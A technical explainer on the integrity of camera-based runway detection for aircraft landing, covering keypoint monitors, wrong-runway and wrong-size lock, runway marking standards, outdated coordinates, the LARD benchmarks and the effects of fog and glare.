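More keypoints average out noise and give the monitor more to compare. Bruvik and colleagues simulated this with a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, 1-pixel noise, and a camera 1 km from the threshold and 150 m up. They placed the extra keypoints along the runway edges and monitored single faults. The along-track protection level fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to roughly 32 m with twenty and below 26 m with thirty.

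Most of that gain comes from using more than the four corners, which leave only two spare measurements, while thirty keypoints leave 54. Once there is enough redundancy, the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of keypoints, as it does between twenty and thirty. The figures don't carry over directly to the example aircraft because the camera was much higher than on a normal approach, where a 3° path passes about 70 m above the ground at that point.

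Adding keypoints also makes a fault more likely. If each of thirty keypoints fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴, the probability that two or more fail together is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. That is over 40 per cent of a 10⁻⁵ budget and about twenty times a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The monitor would therefore also have to cover pairs of faults, which the counting rule permits with five or more keypoints. Bruvik and colleagues also calculated the bounds for pairs. Covering pairs raises the protection level, but the increase shrinks as keypoints are added.

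A real network also has to find the extra points, and a plain runway edge has no natural landmark halfway along it. Fritsch and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict whole edges and the centreline as well as corners. They tested it on 683 real images from 38 approaches to airports not in the training data. Only 77.7 per cent of the images showed three or more corners, partly because the near corners leave the picture late in the approach. Some images came from beyond the threshold, where Category I guidance has already ended.

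A network that predicted only corners located at least three of them acceptably in 71.3 per cent of the images. With the four edges added, 99.0 per cent had at least three usable features. Computing a pose takes at least three features, and a residual check needs more, so these percentages do not show how often the pose could also be checked. Edges also add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each corner lies where two edges meet. A network that mistakes the far edge is likely to misplace both far corners too. Fritsch and colleagues have not yet tested how the edges affect position accuracy.

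If inertial sensors supply the attitude, three unknowns remain. By the counting rule, four corners then allow two faults instead of one, since $4-1.5=2.5$. With pitch no longer unknown, Bruvik and colleagues' along-track protection level at 2 km falls about fivefold, from over 700 m to just under 140 m, though they describe the overall improvement as about tenfold. In the example with the misplaced far end, the residual would rise from about two standard deviations to six, and the monitor would usually reject the image.

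These bounds treat the supplied attitude as exact. In the example, a pitch error of 0.05° moves the whole runway by about 6 pixels in the image. The solver's height estimate would then be off by about 4 m and its distance estimate by nearly 40 m, but the residual would usually stay below the threshold. A usable protection level would need to allow for errors in the inertial sensors and in the camera's alignment with them.

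## Locking on to the wrong runway

In a *wrong-runway lock*, the network finds the wrong runway, or a taxiway or road, and places its corners correctly in the image. The software then matches those corners to the surveyed coordinates of the intended runway. Extra keypoints and a separately measured attitude help when some of the keypoints are wrong, but they do not help here because every keypoint is accurate for the surface the network found. The detector's confidence score reflects only how much an object looks like a runway, not whether the crew has clearance to use it.

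### Why the residual is zero

Runways 28L and 28R at San Francisco are parallel, and their centrelines are 750 feet (229 m) apart. To a landing pilot, 28R is the one on the right. Suppose for now that the two are identical and their thresholds are level. Let $X_k$ be the position of corner $k$ of the intended runway, $d$ the displacement from the intended runway to the other one, and $p$ the true position of the aircraft. A camera records only the direction to each corner, which depends on the difference between the corner's position and its own. For a fixed attitude, therefore,

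$$\pi(X_k+d;\;p)=\pi(X_k;\;p-d)$$

The left side is where the other runway's corners appear from the aircraft's true position. The right side is where the intended runway's corners would appear if the aircraft were displaced by $-d$. The two sides are equal for every corner, and the solver has only the intended runway's coordinates, so it returns the position $p-d$ with the correct attitude and zero residual.

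If the aircraft is on the centreline of 28R and the network finds 28L, the solver places the aircraft 229 m right of its true position. This error is nearly six times the 40 m alert limit. Guidance then steers the aircraft left until the computed deviation reaches zero. At that point the aircraft is lined up with 28L, and the display shows it on its path.

Real measurements contain the same noise when the system locks on to the wrong runway as when it locks on to the right one, so the residual follows its usual distribution. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, about once in 100,000 images with the threshold of 4.8 standard deviations used above.

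Bruvik and colleagues use a linear approximation to show that some faults leave no residual. The result for parallel runways needs no approximation, so it holds whether the displacement is 229 m or 20 km, and it also applies to a similar runway at the wrong airport. Using thirty keypoints along the edges instead of four would not reveal the error, because they would all shift together and fit just as well. The protection level does not grow either, because the software computes it from the viewing geometry, the pixel noise and the assumption that at most one corner is faulty.

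If the other runway points in a different direction, the solver also returns a wrong heading, still with zero residual. A compass or inertial sensor would reveal that error, but it can't help with parallel runways because the computed heading is correct.

### Runways of a different size

A camera cannot tell a small runway nearby from a large one further away. If the other runway is $s$ times the size of the intended one, with the same proportions, then

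$$\pi(sX_k+d;\;p)=\pi\!\left(X_k;\;\frac{p-d}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the database describes a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, but the network has found one 40 m wide and 2.4 km long, so that $s=0.8$. The aircraft is 2 km from the smaller runway's threshold and 105 m up. The solver divides both distances by 0.8 and returns 2.5 km and 131 m, again with no residual. The angle to the threshold is still 3°, so the aircraft appears to be on the correct slope. But when the computed height reaches 60 m, the true height is only 48 m. In Daedalean's flight tests, the wrong runway width in the database caused the same kind of error.

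A difference in width alone leaves a residual, because the runway's proportions change. The table gives results for the example aircraft and camera, with 1-pixel noise. The computed distance and height come from a solver that also estimates attitude.

| Runway in the image | Computed distance | Computed height | Residual, attitude estimated | Residual, attitude supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m × 3,000 m (identical) | 2,000 m | 105 m | 0 | 0 |
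| 40 m × 2,400 m (same proportions) | 2,500 m | 131 m | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m × 3,000 m (narrower only) | about 2,230 m | about 123 m | 2.9 standard deviations | 9.9 standard deviations |

When the solver has to estimate attitude, it can fit most of a 5 m difference in runway width with a greater distance and height and a pitch change of about 0.14°. The residual is then below the threshold, so the monitor would nearly always accept an 18 m height error, which exceeds the vertical alert limit. The other runway would have to be about 13 m narrower for the residual to reach seven standard deviations, the size the monitor can detect reliably enough. If inertial sensors supply an accurate attitude, a 5 m difference is enough for the monitor to detect the error reliably.

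The San Francisco runways are harder to tell apart. Both are 200 feet (61 m) wide, and 28R is about 150 m longer than 28L. For an aircraft 2 km out, mistaking 28L for 28R would leave a residual of about 1.5 standard deviations. Supplying attitude would raise the residual to about 4.4, but the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is then about 5.6, so the monitor would usually accept the wrong runway in either case.

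Taxiways for large aircraft are typically about 23 m wide. If the network marked a 3 km length of taxiway as the example runway, the residual would be about eleven standard deviations and the monitor would reject the image. But a taxiway has no threshold markings to show where the corners belong, so the network could place the near and far corners only 1,380 m apart. The marked section would then have the runway's proportions, and the residual would be zero.

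### The same mistake by pilots

On 7 July 2017 the crew of Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320, made a visual approach to San Francisco at night. They were cleared to land on runway 28R but lined up with Taxiway C, which runs parallel to it on the right. Four airliners were waiting there to take off, including Boeing 787s, which stand almost 56 feet high. The FAA's *Incorrect Airport Surface Approaches and Landings*, a safety alert issued six weeks later, describes how the crew asked the control tower about traffic on the runway and were told it was clear. Someone on a waiting aircraft then broadcast that the jet was "on the taxiway". According to *Flying*, the pilots advanced the thrust levers at about 85 feet and the aircraft sank to 59 feet before it climbed.

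Runway 28L was closed that night. Its runway and approach lights were off, and a flashing lighted X about 6 m wide marked its threshold, while the lights of 28R were on, according to investigators quoted in Fortune (2017). The Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew mistook the taxiway for 28R because they did not realise that 28L was closed. The closure was in the crew's paperwork, but the NTSB found that its presentation did not convey its importance. Pilots who expect two open runways can easily mistake the only lit one for 28L and the next surface to its right for 28R.

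The GAJSC, a joint safety committee of the US government and the aviation industry, cites an FAA count of 1,641 approaches and landings on incorrect surfaces between October 2016 and December 2022, or about five a week. General aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, accounted for 83 per cent of them. In the committee's own study of 2,786 reports, approaches to the wrong runway were the most common, followed by landings on the wrong runway, then approaches and landings at the wrong airport, and finally taxiway landings. The committee warns pilots especially about parallel runways with offset thresholds, because the visually dominant runway may be the wrong one. A detector that chooses a runway by confidence score could make the same mistake.

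The FAA estimates that about 75 per cent of incidents involve parallel runways (Flight Safety Australia, 2018). The same source reports that 89 per cent happened in daylight, though this may only mean that most light aircraft fly by day. European operators reported 82 incorrect approaches and landings between 2007 and 2017, according to EASA's *Incorrect Airport Surface Approaches and Landings* (2018). For airlines, *Wrong-Surface Events* cites an industry review that found 164 usable reports of incorrect line-ups, or about one per 156,088 flights.

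The airline figure is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, about thirty times the integrity budget of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. It is not a fault rate for a camera, because the counts depend on what people report and include mistakes that pilots or controllers corrected in time. Calculating a fault rate would also mean dividing the number of faults by the number of approaches with a second, confusable surface in view, which nobody has counted.

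Pilots and networks also choose the wrong runway for different reasons. Among pilots, the GAJSC mainly found failures to cross-check, ignored procedures, poor planning, misunderstood communications, distraction and the expectation of a familiar runway. Fatigue and misheard clearances don't affect a network, but it can fail on scenes that would not confuse any pilot, and it can't account for a runway closure unless someone supplies that information.

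A pooled rate would also hide differences between airports. The FAA publishes warning graphics for particular airports with a history of misalignment, mapped on its *Arrival Alert Notices (AAN)* page. A network's mistakes could be even more concentrated, because it tends to repeat an error when the same runways appear in similar light. It might choose the wrong runway on most mornings at one airport and never at another. Because the airport being approached is known, the rule that Walter and colleagues apply to WAAS forbids averaging the two airports' error rates.

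### Telling two runways apart

Choosing between the runways requires information beyond the four corners. The simplest option is a rough position from another sensor. For each nearby runway, the software calculates where the aircraft would be if the network had found that runway, then accepts the result closest to the independent position. This method selects the wrong runway when the independent position is off by more than half the runway spacing in the direction of the wrong runway.

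Thys and colleagues allow their monitor to miss one dangerous fault in a thousand. If the independent position has Gaussian errors, half the spacing must then be at least 3.1 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most about a sixth of the spacing. This limit is 37 m for San Francisco's runways and 24 m for a taxiway 150 m from the runway.

Satellite navigation normally meets this requirement easily, because even an uncorrected position is usually accurate to within several metres. Thys and colleagues also suggest using an external position to limit where in the image the network searches for the runway. But their camera is a backup for satellite outages. If only the corrections are lost, the uncorrected position can still identify the runway. Jamming removes that position, and spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals, can shift it towards the wrong runway.

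An inertial system keeps working without satellite data, but its position estimate drifts. A navigation-grade unit typically drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, or half a metre per second. At that rate, the error reaches 37 m after 72 seconds, about halfway through a 150-second approach. The drift is usually slower just after an outage begins, because satellite data had been correcting the unit's speed estimate until then. If the aircraft lost satellite navigation an hour before landing, the error could be eight times the distance between the runways.

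The inertial position is also independent of the camera only until the camera starts to correct it. Once the filter has accepted several images of the wrong runway, the combined position moves towards an incorrect position, and later images are consistent with it. The check therefore has to happen before the first camera measurement enters the filter.

Another common safeguard can make a wrong first lock last longer. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a filter that compares each detected landmark with its position in the previous frame. If the landmark has jumped too far, the filter ignores the detection and uses its own prediction. This stops a correct lock from jumping to the neighbouring runway, but it would also reject the correct runway if the first lock was on the wrong one.

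The safest time to confirm the lock is while satellite navigation still works. In Thys and colleagues' design, comparing the satellite and camera solutions before the outage would immediately reveal a 229 m disagreement. The camera could then track the confirmed runway through the outage. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation before the runway comes into view cannot make this comparison and must rely on its inertial position or another aid.

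The ILS localiser, the radio beam that marks a runway's centreline, would show which of two parallel runways an aircraft is lined up with in most cases. Its needle normally reaches full deflection about 107 m from the centreline at the threshold and, for a runway as long as 28R, about 160 m from it at 2 km out. The needle in an aircraft lined up with 28L would therefore be fully deflected if tuned to 28R's localiser. But a crew with a working ILS would normally use it for guidance, so this check is often unavailable when the camera is needed most. Thys and colleagues also note that aviation authorities are reducing conventional radio aids to a minimum network.

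A radio check also fails if someone has selected the wrong runway. EASA describes a crew in June 2017 who were cleared for an ILS approach to 03L but followed the beam for 03R because of a wrong setting in the flight management system. In August 2016, another crew cleared for 07L tuned the radio beacon for 07R. If a camera system takes its runway coordinates from the same flight management system, one wrong entry can set the camera, the radio and the planned satellite path for the wrong runway, so all three agree. Cross-checks between sensors confirm only that the aircraft is approaching the selected runway, and the crew or controller still has to confirm that the selection is right.

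The number and letter painted at the threshold identify the runway, but they are hard to read from a distance. On American runways the characters are 60 feet (18 m) long. On a 3° slope, they are about 3.5 pixels tall in the example camera's image from 2 km out, and about 6 pixels tall at the decision height. A network could hardly tell an L from an R before that point, when the crew has to see the runway anyway.

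The layout of several runways is visible much earlier. If the network finds both runways at San Francisco, the left one must be 28L. Swapping them would put each about 229 m out of place in opposite directions, which no single aircraft position can explain. Software that uses the layout must know which runways are closed or unlit, or it could repeat the mistake of flight 759. It can measure the spacing more precisely than a pilot can, so it would mistake a runway and a taxiway for a pair of runways only if their spacing was nearly the same. Three equally spaced parallel runways would still be ambiguous if the network found only two of them.

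Height needs a separate check because a runway of the wrong size can be in exactly the right direction. A barometric or radio altimeter could reveal the 26 m height error in the example above if the pressure setting or the terrain data were accurate enough.

Controllers also have independent information. The FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026* describes software at 43 airports that combines radar with other sensors and alerts controllers when an aircraft lines up with a taxiway. The software detected more than 70 potential taxiway landings between 2018 and 2023. A newer tool, Approach Runway Verification, divides the airspace before the runways into zones and compares each aircraft's track with the runway in its flight data. The FAA's fact sheet *Approach Runway Verification* lists alerts for closed runways, taxiways and wrong airports, but none for an open parallel runway. After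 flight 759, the NTSB recommended a cockpit alert for aircraft that are not aligned with a runway surface. This alert would not sound if an aircraft lined up with an open 28L instead of 28R, because the aircraft would still be aligned with a runway.

### The one-runway rule

The ODD built around LARD requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, so the detector doesn't have to choose between runways. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain that they introduced the rule because they wanted the detector to find the landing runway, but judged that without further support it could hardly select that runway from several parallel ones. They add that designers have to take the restriction back to the system level, where it may force a change in the architecture or the operating conditions.

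At San Francisco's runway spacing, if the two aiming points are level, an aircraft on the centreline of 28R enters the ODD about 3.3 km from the aiming point and reaches the decision height at about 1.1 km. At 70 m/s, the rule therefore forbids camera guidance for the first 33 seconds inside 28R's cone and allows it for about 30 seconds before the decision height.

For an aircraft on its centreline, runways more than about 390 m apart satisfy the rule over the whole distance. But the cone also includes aircraft that have strayed up to 4° towards the other runway, which need a spacing of about 780 m. Airports with closer parallel runways are partly or wholly outside the ODD, depending on where in the approach the system has to start working. According to *LARD 2.0*, which extends the dataset to such airports, airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. The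 rule affects a smaller share, because some of these airports have runways that cross or are far apart.

The detector can lock on to the wrong runway even when the rule is satisfied. Cappi and colleagues specify in a footnote that another runway may be visible, as long as the aircraft is outside its cone. At 2 km from the threshold of 28R, the aircraft is 5.7° off 28L's centreline, measured from 28L's aiming point, so it is inside only 28R's cone. But 28L is in full view, about 6.5° to the left, and the detector can choose it. The rule also covers only runways, so Taxiway C would not have put flight 759 outside the ODD.

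To enforce the rule in flight, the ODD monitor needs the aircraft's position, which Dario and colleagues assume comes from a sensor similar to GPS. If the satellites are unavailable and the monitor instead uses a position estimated from camera images, an aircraft 2 km out and lined up with 28L appears to be on the centreline of 28R. The monitor would correctly find that the aircraft is inside exactly one cone, but would identify the wrong runway.

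## Markings and runways unlike the training data

A detector that finds the intended runway can still lead the aircraft to the wrong place. It may misread the markings, for example by mistaking the end of the pavement for the threshold. It may also read the markings correctly while the stored coordinates predate a recent change to the runway. More varied training images help with misread markings but not with outdated coordinates.

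### What the standards fix

The international rules for runway markings are in ICAO's *Annex 14* (2022), whose latest amendment took effect in November 2025. American airports follow the FAA's *AC 150/5340-1M* (2019). ICAO requires white paint on runways and yellow on taxiways, and specifies the main runway markings closely:

- **Runway number:** two digits for the magnetic direction of landing in tens of degrees, plus a letter if there are parallel runways.
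- **Threshold stripes (the "piano"):** stripes at least 30 m long and about 1.8 m wide, starting 6 m beyond the threshold. A runway 45 m wide has 12 of them and a runway 60 m wide has 16.
- **Centreline:** a broken line in which one stripe and one gap together measure 50 to 75 m.
- **Aiming point:** two broad stripes that begin at least 150 to 400 m beyond the threshold, depending on the landing distance available.
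- **Touchdown zone:** one to six pairs of bars, normally 150 m apart.

From 2 km away, each threshold stripe is roughly 7 pixels wide and 6 pixels tall in the example camera's image, so the stripes are a useful cue for the near end of the runway.

However, the paint does not always reach the edge of the runway. The threshold stripes stop 3 m short of it, and on runways wider than 60 m, ICAO recommends side stripes 30 m from the centreline. On a 75 m wide runway, each painted edge is therefore about 7.5 m inside the paved edge. If the network detects the painted edges but the database records the paved width, the runway appears narrower than recorded. In the earlier example of a mistaken runway, a 5 m difference in width caused an 18 m height error.

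### What still varies

Even standard markings differ between runways. For a runway as long as the example's, ICAO sets a minimum distance of 400 m from the threshold to the aiming point, while Ducoffe and colleagues describe a landing with the aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold. The FAA's 2010 standard, since replaced, required airports to publish a note for pilots if the distance was 372 m or more. A system that used the aiming point as a keypoint and always assumed 300 m would be 100 m out on some runways, or about 5 m in height on a 3° slope.

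The threshold can also move. Aircraft must not touch down before a *displaced threshold*, although they can usually still take off from the pavement in front of it. In American usage, a *relocated threshold* closes that pavement altogether. ICAO recommends marking a displaced threshold with a line across the runway at least 1.8 m wide. The American bar is 3 m wide, according to the FAA's *Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, a chapter of its manual for pilots. For a temporary displacement, ICAO requires airports to hide the old markings and turn the centreline before the new threshold into arrows. The FAA warns pilots that a relocation can last from a few hours to several months, and that the old markings may remain.

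A temporarily closed runway in the United States normally has a yellow cross or a raised, lighted cross at each end, but the FAA warns that there may be no visual sign. A vision-based system could then guide the aircraft accurately to a runway where it must not land.

Paint also looks different as conditions change. Tyres leave rubber on it, and ICAO lets airports adjust the spacing of the aiming-point stripes to reduce the build-up. Where frost lifts the ground, the FAA allows markings made of painted lines 10 to 20 cm wide, with gaps of up to the same width. At 2 km, one pixel of the example camera covers about 27 cm, so these markings look solid but can have as little as half the usual contrast. The FAA bans them on Category II and III runways but not on Category I. Snow can hide the paint completely, and ICAO has a separate standard for edge markers on snow-covered runways. For unpaved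 runways, ICAO recommends numbers and threshold stripes only "so far as practicable", and the FAA has yet to add a chapter on these runways.

### Misread thresholds

Removing old markings can leave a misleading pattern. *What's on Your Runway?* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a construction project at Chicago O'Hare in 2009 that relocated the threshold of runway 28. On 14 May, the crew of an MD-80 touched down on the closed section, saw the barricades and went around. The airport had removed the markings there, but this left clean concrete that looked like fresh paint from the air. Yellow chevrons marked the closed pavement and met the standard, but they were hard to see from a distance. The airport then doubled the width of the chevrons, ground up the old touchdown area and painted parts of it black.

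A network could mistake a bright rectangle at the end of a runway for the threshold stripes (the "piano"), which it resembles. The FAA tells airports not to paint over old markings, because this preserves their shape and has misled pilots. Airports must instead strip a larger rectangle around each marking. This should make the old marking unreadable, but it also leaves a pattern that few training images are likely to contain.

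### Correct reading, old coordinates

Navigation databases normally follow a 28-day update cycle, so a brief relocation can begin and end between two updates. Changes also happen off schedule. The closure at O'Hare began a day earlier than planned, but controllers' placards still showed the later date. Two airliners landing from the other direction rolled into the closed section that day.

Suppose the airport moves the threshold of the example runway 300 m further along, and the aircraft should touch down 300 m beyond the new threshold. If it follows the camera guidance to the ground, it touches down at

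$$T = m + (a - s)$$

where every distance starts from the old threshold. Here $m$ is the true position of the near end that the network finds, $s$ is the stored position of that end, and $a$ is the touchdown point on the planned path. The correct value of $T$ is 600 m.

| Near end found | Stored corners | Planned path | Touchdown beyond new threshold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Old | Old | 300 m | None |
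| New | Old | New | 600 m | 300 m long |
| New | New | Old | 0 m | 300 m short |
| Old | Old | Old | 0 m | 300 m short |
| Old | New | New | 0 m | 300 m short |

In the first row, two errors cancel because the system places the aircraft 300 m too far back and the path also ends 300 m too early. Updating only half of the data is dangerous. If the crew loads the new path but the camera keeps the old corners, the aircraft lands 300 m long and loses that much stopping distance. If the camera has the new corners but the path is old, the aircraft reaches the ground at the new threshold, which it should cross at a height of about 16 m. Just before that, it flies very low over pavement that may have barriers and vehicles on it.

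A 300 m shift along a 3° path changes the height by 15.7 m at every point of the descent, which exceeds the vertical alert limit of 10 to 15 m. Even the case in the first row is safe only if the aircraft navigates by camera alone. Satellite navigation gives the true position, so a filter that blends the camera and satellite estimates would bring the aircraft down between the correct point and 300 m short of it.

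The residual may reveal the old coordinates, because the far end of the runway has not moved and the visible runway is 2,700 m long instead of the 3,000 m in the database. However, for the example aircraft 2 km from the new threshold, a solver that also estimates attitude can fit most of this difference with a small change in pitch. The residual is then about 3.3 standard deviations, below the detection threshold of 4.8, so the monitor would usually accept the image. The height estimate would also be about 5 m too low, though this extra error shrinks as the aircraft gets closer.

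If inertial sensors supply an accurate attitude, the residual rises to about ten standard deviations and the monitor rejects the image. It would reject images on every approach until someone updated the database. These rejections are safe but reduce availability. No residual can reveal the error in the fourth row of the table, where the network finds the old threshold and the database matches it.

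Smaller coordinate errors are common. *LARD 2.0* started from an open database of runway corners and found that the positions were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more where airports had repainted their markings. The same runway also appeared in slightly different places in different image sources. *LARD 2.0* therefore corrected the corners separately for each source by placing a virtual camera above every threshold, training a detector to find the piano-key threshold markings, and projecting their corners back to the ground. This made the labels match the images, but it also removed outdated coordinates from the benchmark, so its scores don't measure the effect of that fault.

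### Why tests must hold out whole runways

As Dario and colleagues warned, a random split of images lets a network score well by recognising runways it has already seen. Nearby runways can also share pavement and surroundings, so *LARD 2.0* assigns each airport entirely to either training or testing.

Extra images of a runway also add little evidence. If the errors on any two images of one runway have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth only

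$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration, 450 images are worth about ten independent images and 30 are worth about eight. Photographing 15 new runways 30 times each would therefore provide about twelve times as much evidence as taking 450 pictures of one.

For faults tied to a particular runway's appearance, the relevant sample size is the number of runways. *LARD 2.0* covers nearly 980, apparently counting each landing direction separately, and about 490 of them are available for testing. A network that worked on all 490 could still fail on up to 0.6 per cent of similar runways, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runways without a failure, roughly thirty times as many as *LARD 2.0* covers.

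### What LARD 2.0 measured

*LARD 2.0* covers the 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports that had good enough imagery. It renders the same aircraft positions in three sources based on satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Each runway could yield 30 images per source, spread over three distance bands from 6 km to 280 m before the threshold. Removing faulty images left about 110,000.

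Most of these airports have several runways, so the new ODD no longer requires the aircraft to be in only one approach cone. The software labels every runway whose cone contains the aircraft as "In ODD". It labels a runway "Extended ODD" if some parameter is outside its range but within twice the limit.

The researchers then trained one detector to find only In ODD runways and another to find both kinds. They scored both detectors by *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses runways, reports false ones or draws boxes that fit poorly. They also introduced e-mAP, a variant that does not penalise a detector for finding or missing an Extended ODD runway.

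| Runways used as training targets | Score on In ODD only | Score on both kinds | e-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| In ODD and Extended ODD | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 |

The strict score counts a correctly found runway just outside the ODD as a false detection, so the second detector's low score of 0.627 does not mean that it was poor inside the ODD. Under e-mAP, the two detectors are nearly equal. The results also show that training does not confine a detector to its ODD. The first detector found about 57 per cent of the Extended ODD runways, although the researchers had never given it one as a target.

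These scores are for airports that neither detector had seen, but *LARD 2.0* gives no comparable scores for familiar airports, so the drop in score at new ones is unknown. The scores also depend heavily on how closely a box must fit. On In ODD runways, the first detector scored 0.967 when the required overlap was 50 per cent and 0.812 when it was 75 per cent. The benchmark covers only this detection stage and does not test corner positions.

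A detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unseen airports but poorly on images from the other four sources. The test airports were largely the same in every source, so the main cause must have been the rendering. Of the detectors trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth did best overall, and training on all five sources gave the best average. Detectors trained on four sources came close to that average, even on the source left out of their training.

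Real footage is effectively a sixth source, and *LARD 2.0* reports no scores on it. The original LARD dataset has 103 real images of 38 runways. Five of those runways also appear in its synthetic training set, so researchers can test the effect of a real camera separately from the effect of a new runway. But even a perfect result on 103 independent images would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. Fritsch and colleagues tested on more real images, all from airports absent from the training data, but their results don't separate the effect of new airports from the effect of runway corners being out of view.

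### Can markings form a finite catalogue?

The standards list the legal patterns, so engineers could try to test them all. ICAO's rules have five standard runway widths, four aiming-point distances, two touchdown-zone patterns, side stripes that may be present or absent, and a threshold that may be normal, permanently displaced or temporarily displaced. That makes at most 240 combinations, many of which would never occur. A simulator could render every one, and a network that failed on a legal pattern in fresh paint would not be ready.

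If each of six markings can be fresh, worn or missing, every combination has 729 versions, and the catalogue grows to about 175,000. Real wear is also gradual and uneven, and it mixes with rubber, repairs and traces of old paint. *LARD 2.0* can't show how detectors perform on such markings, because it excludes images where markings are badly degraded or missing. Many of those defects came from the satellite imagery, but removing the images left the dataset with cleaner runways than a camera will see.

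The legal patterns also change. The FAA replaced its own threshold pattern with ICAO's when it drafted its 2010 standard. In *Air Traffic Controller*, a US Navy training manual, a runway 200 feet (61 m) wide has ten threshold stripes, each about twice as wide as ICAO's. ICAO's 2025 amendment extended threshold stripes to all paved runways, and *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (ICAO, 2025) gives airports one to two years to add any that are missing. The amendment also introduced signs for temporary changes in runway length, after the ATSB (2025), Australia's transport safety investigator, had identified the lack of them.

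Countries can also deviate from ICAO's standards if they notify ICAO, but ICAO acknowledges that these notices are often late or out of date. Countries do not have to report deviations from ICAO's recommendations, which include the line across a displaced threshold and side stripes on most precision runways, so no central list of deviations can be complete.

Approving runways one at a time would reduce the problem. The crew knows in advance where it is landing, so engineers could test the network on recent images of that runway and check its stored coordinates. The approval would hold only until the runway changed, and someone would have to report the change promptly. On the evening of a serious incident at O'Hare in 2009, more than 70 notices were in force, and the one about the shortened runway was roughly 56th on the list.

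Deliberate changes to a scene must be treated separately from wear and snow. Wear and snow do not depend on the network's weaknesses, so engineers can estimate from observation how often they cause errors. An attacker looks for the most harmful change and can choose the airport and the moment. Attacks have no natural frequency, and years without one do not show that the next is unlikely. An attack may also produce several consistent errors at once, which breaks the assumption that corners fail independently. A fault rate measured on ordinary runways therefore does not cover attacks, and protection has to come from airport security and from position checks that do not use the camera.

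## Fog, glare, blur and other image degradation

Fog and low sun alter the camera image but not the runway or its stored coordinates. How the integrity calculation treats this depends on the effect on the network's output. If the predicted corners only scatter more widely, the network should predict larger standard deviations, and Bruvik and colleagues show that the protection level then grows in proportion. If the corners shift consistently, the error is a bias, which the protection level covers only if one of the fault hypotheses does. If the network finds no runway, the measurement is lost, which mainly threatens continuity.

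A small increase in the noise in corner positions makes the system unavailable. With attitude supplied, the example aircraft's vertical protection level is about 6 m at 1 pixel of noise and reaches the stricter alert limit of 10 m at about 1.7 pixels.

### From brightness to position

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* describes a real image as an error-free one plus random noise in the brightness of each pixel, from sources such as heat in the sensor and blur in the lens. Software finds an edge by looking for a change in brightness, so this noise shifts the edge slightly. For a conventional edge detector, the position error is roughly

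$$\sigma_{\text{edge}}\approx\frac{\sigma_I\,w}{C}$$

where $\sigma_I$ is the brightness noise, $w$ is the width of the edge in pixels and $C$ is the difference in brightness across it. With noise of 5 grey levels, a width of 2 pixels and a difference of 100 levels, the error is 0.1 pixels. A neural network uses more of the picture than a single edge, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how its errors grow.

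Fog mainly reduces $C$. It scatters light from the runway out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it, so the contrast falls exponentially with distance:

$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so $\beta$ is about 3 divided by the visibility. The table applies this to the example aircraft, which is 2 km from the near end of the runway and 5 km from the far end.

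| Visibility | Contrast left at near end | Contrast left at far end | Edge error at far end, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 74% | 47% | 2 times |
| 10 km | 55% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 5 km | 30% | 5% | 20 times |
| 2 km | 5% | 0.06% | edge lost |

Haze therefore increases the noise at the far corners long before it affects the near ones. It could also bias the far corners, if the network marks the end of the runway at the point where it fades from view. Suppose this puts the far end 184 m too close, as in the earlier example. With attitude supplied and 1 pixel of noise, the residual is about six standard deviations, just above the monitor's threshold of 5.6. If the network doubles its predicted standard deviation for the hazy corners, the residual falls to about four and the monitor usually accepts the image. But the solver also gives those corners less weight, so the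 height error drops from about 3 m to 1.4 m.

In thicker fog, vision systems lose the measurement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones. The detector's mean average precision fell by 96 per cent between clear air and the thickest fog, mainly because it missed drones and its confidence scores dropped. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog.

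Category I operations normally allow landings with a visibility along the runway as low as 550 m. At the decision height, the aircraft is about 850 m from the threshold, and in that visibility only about 1 per cent of the runway markings' contrast remains at that distance. Crews can land in such conditions because bright approach lights extend towards them from the runway. A camera that relies on the runway's painted corners would have almost no contrast with which to locate them.

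Low sun tends to cause bias. It can saturate pixels, giving them more light than the sensor can measure, and light scattered inside the lens spreads bright areas into their surroundings. If glare spreads every runway corner outwards by 3 pixels, the solver puts the example aircraft about 80 m too close and 3.5 m too low, even with attitude supplied. The residual is only about 3.6 standard deviations, so the monitor usually accepts the image. If the runway's edges are lost in a bright background instead, the errors reverse and the aircraft appears about 3.5 m higher than it is, which is more dangerous.

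Blur increases $w$. If the aircraft pitches at 2° per second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, every edge smears over about 2.6 pixels. This increases the noise, and it also adds a bias of 1.3 pixels to every corner if the software matches the image to the aircraft's attitude at the start of the exposure instead of the middle. Poor focus also widens edges, and it rounds off corners, which can shift their apparent positions inwards.

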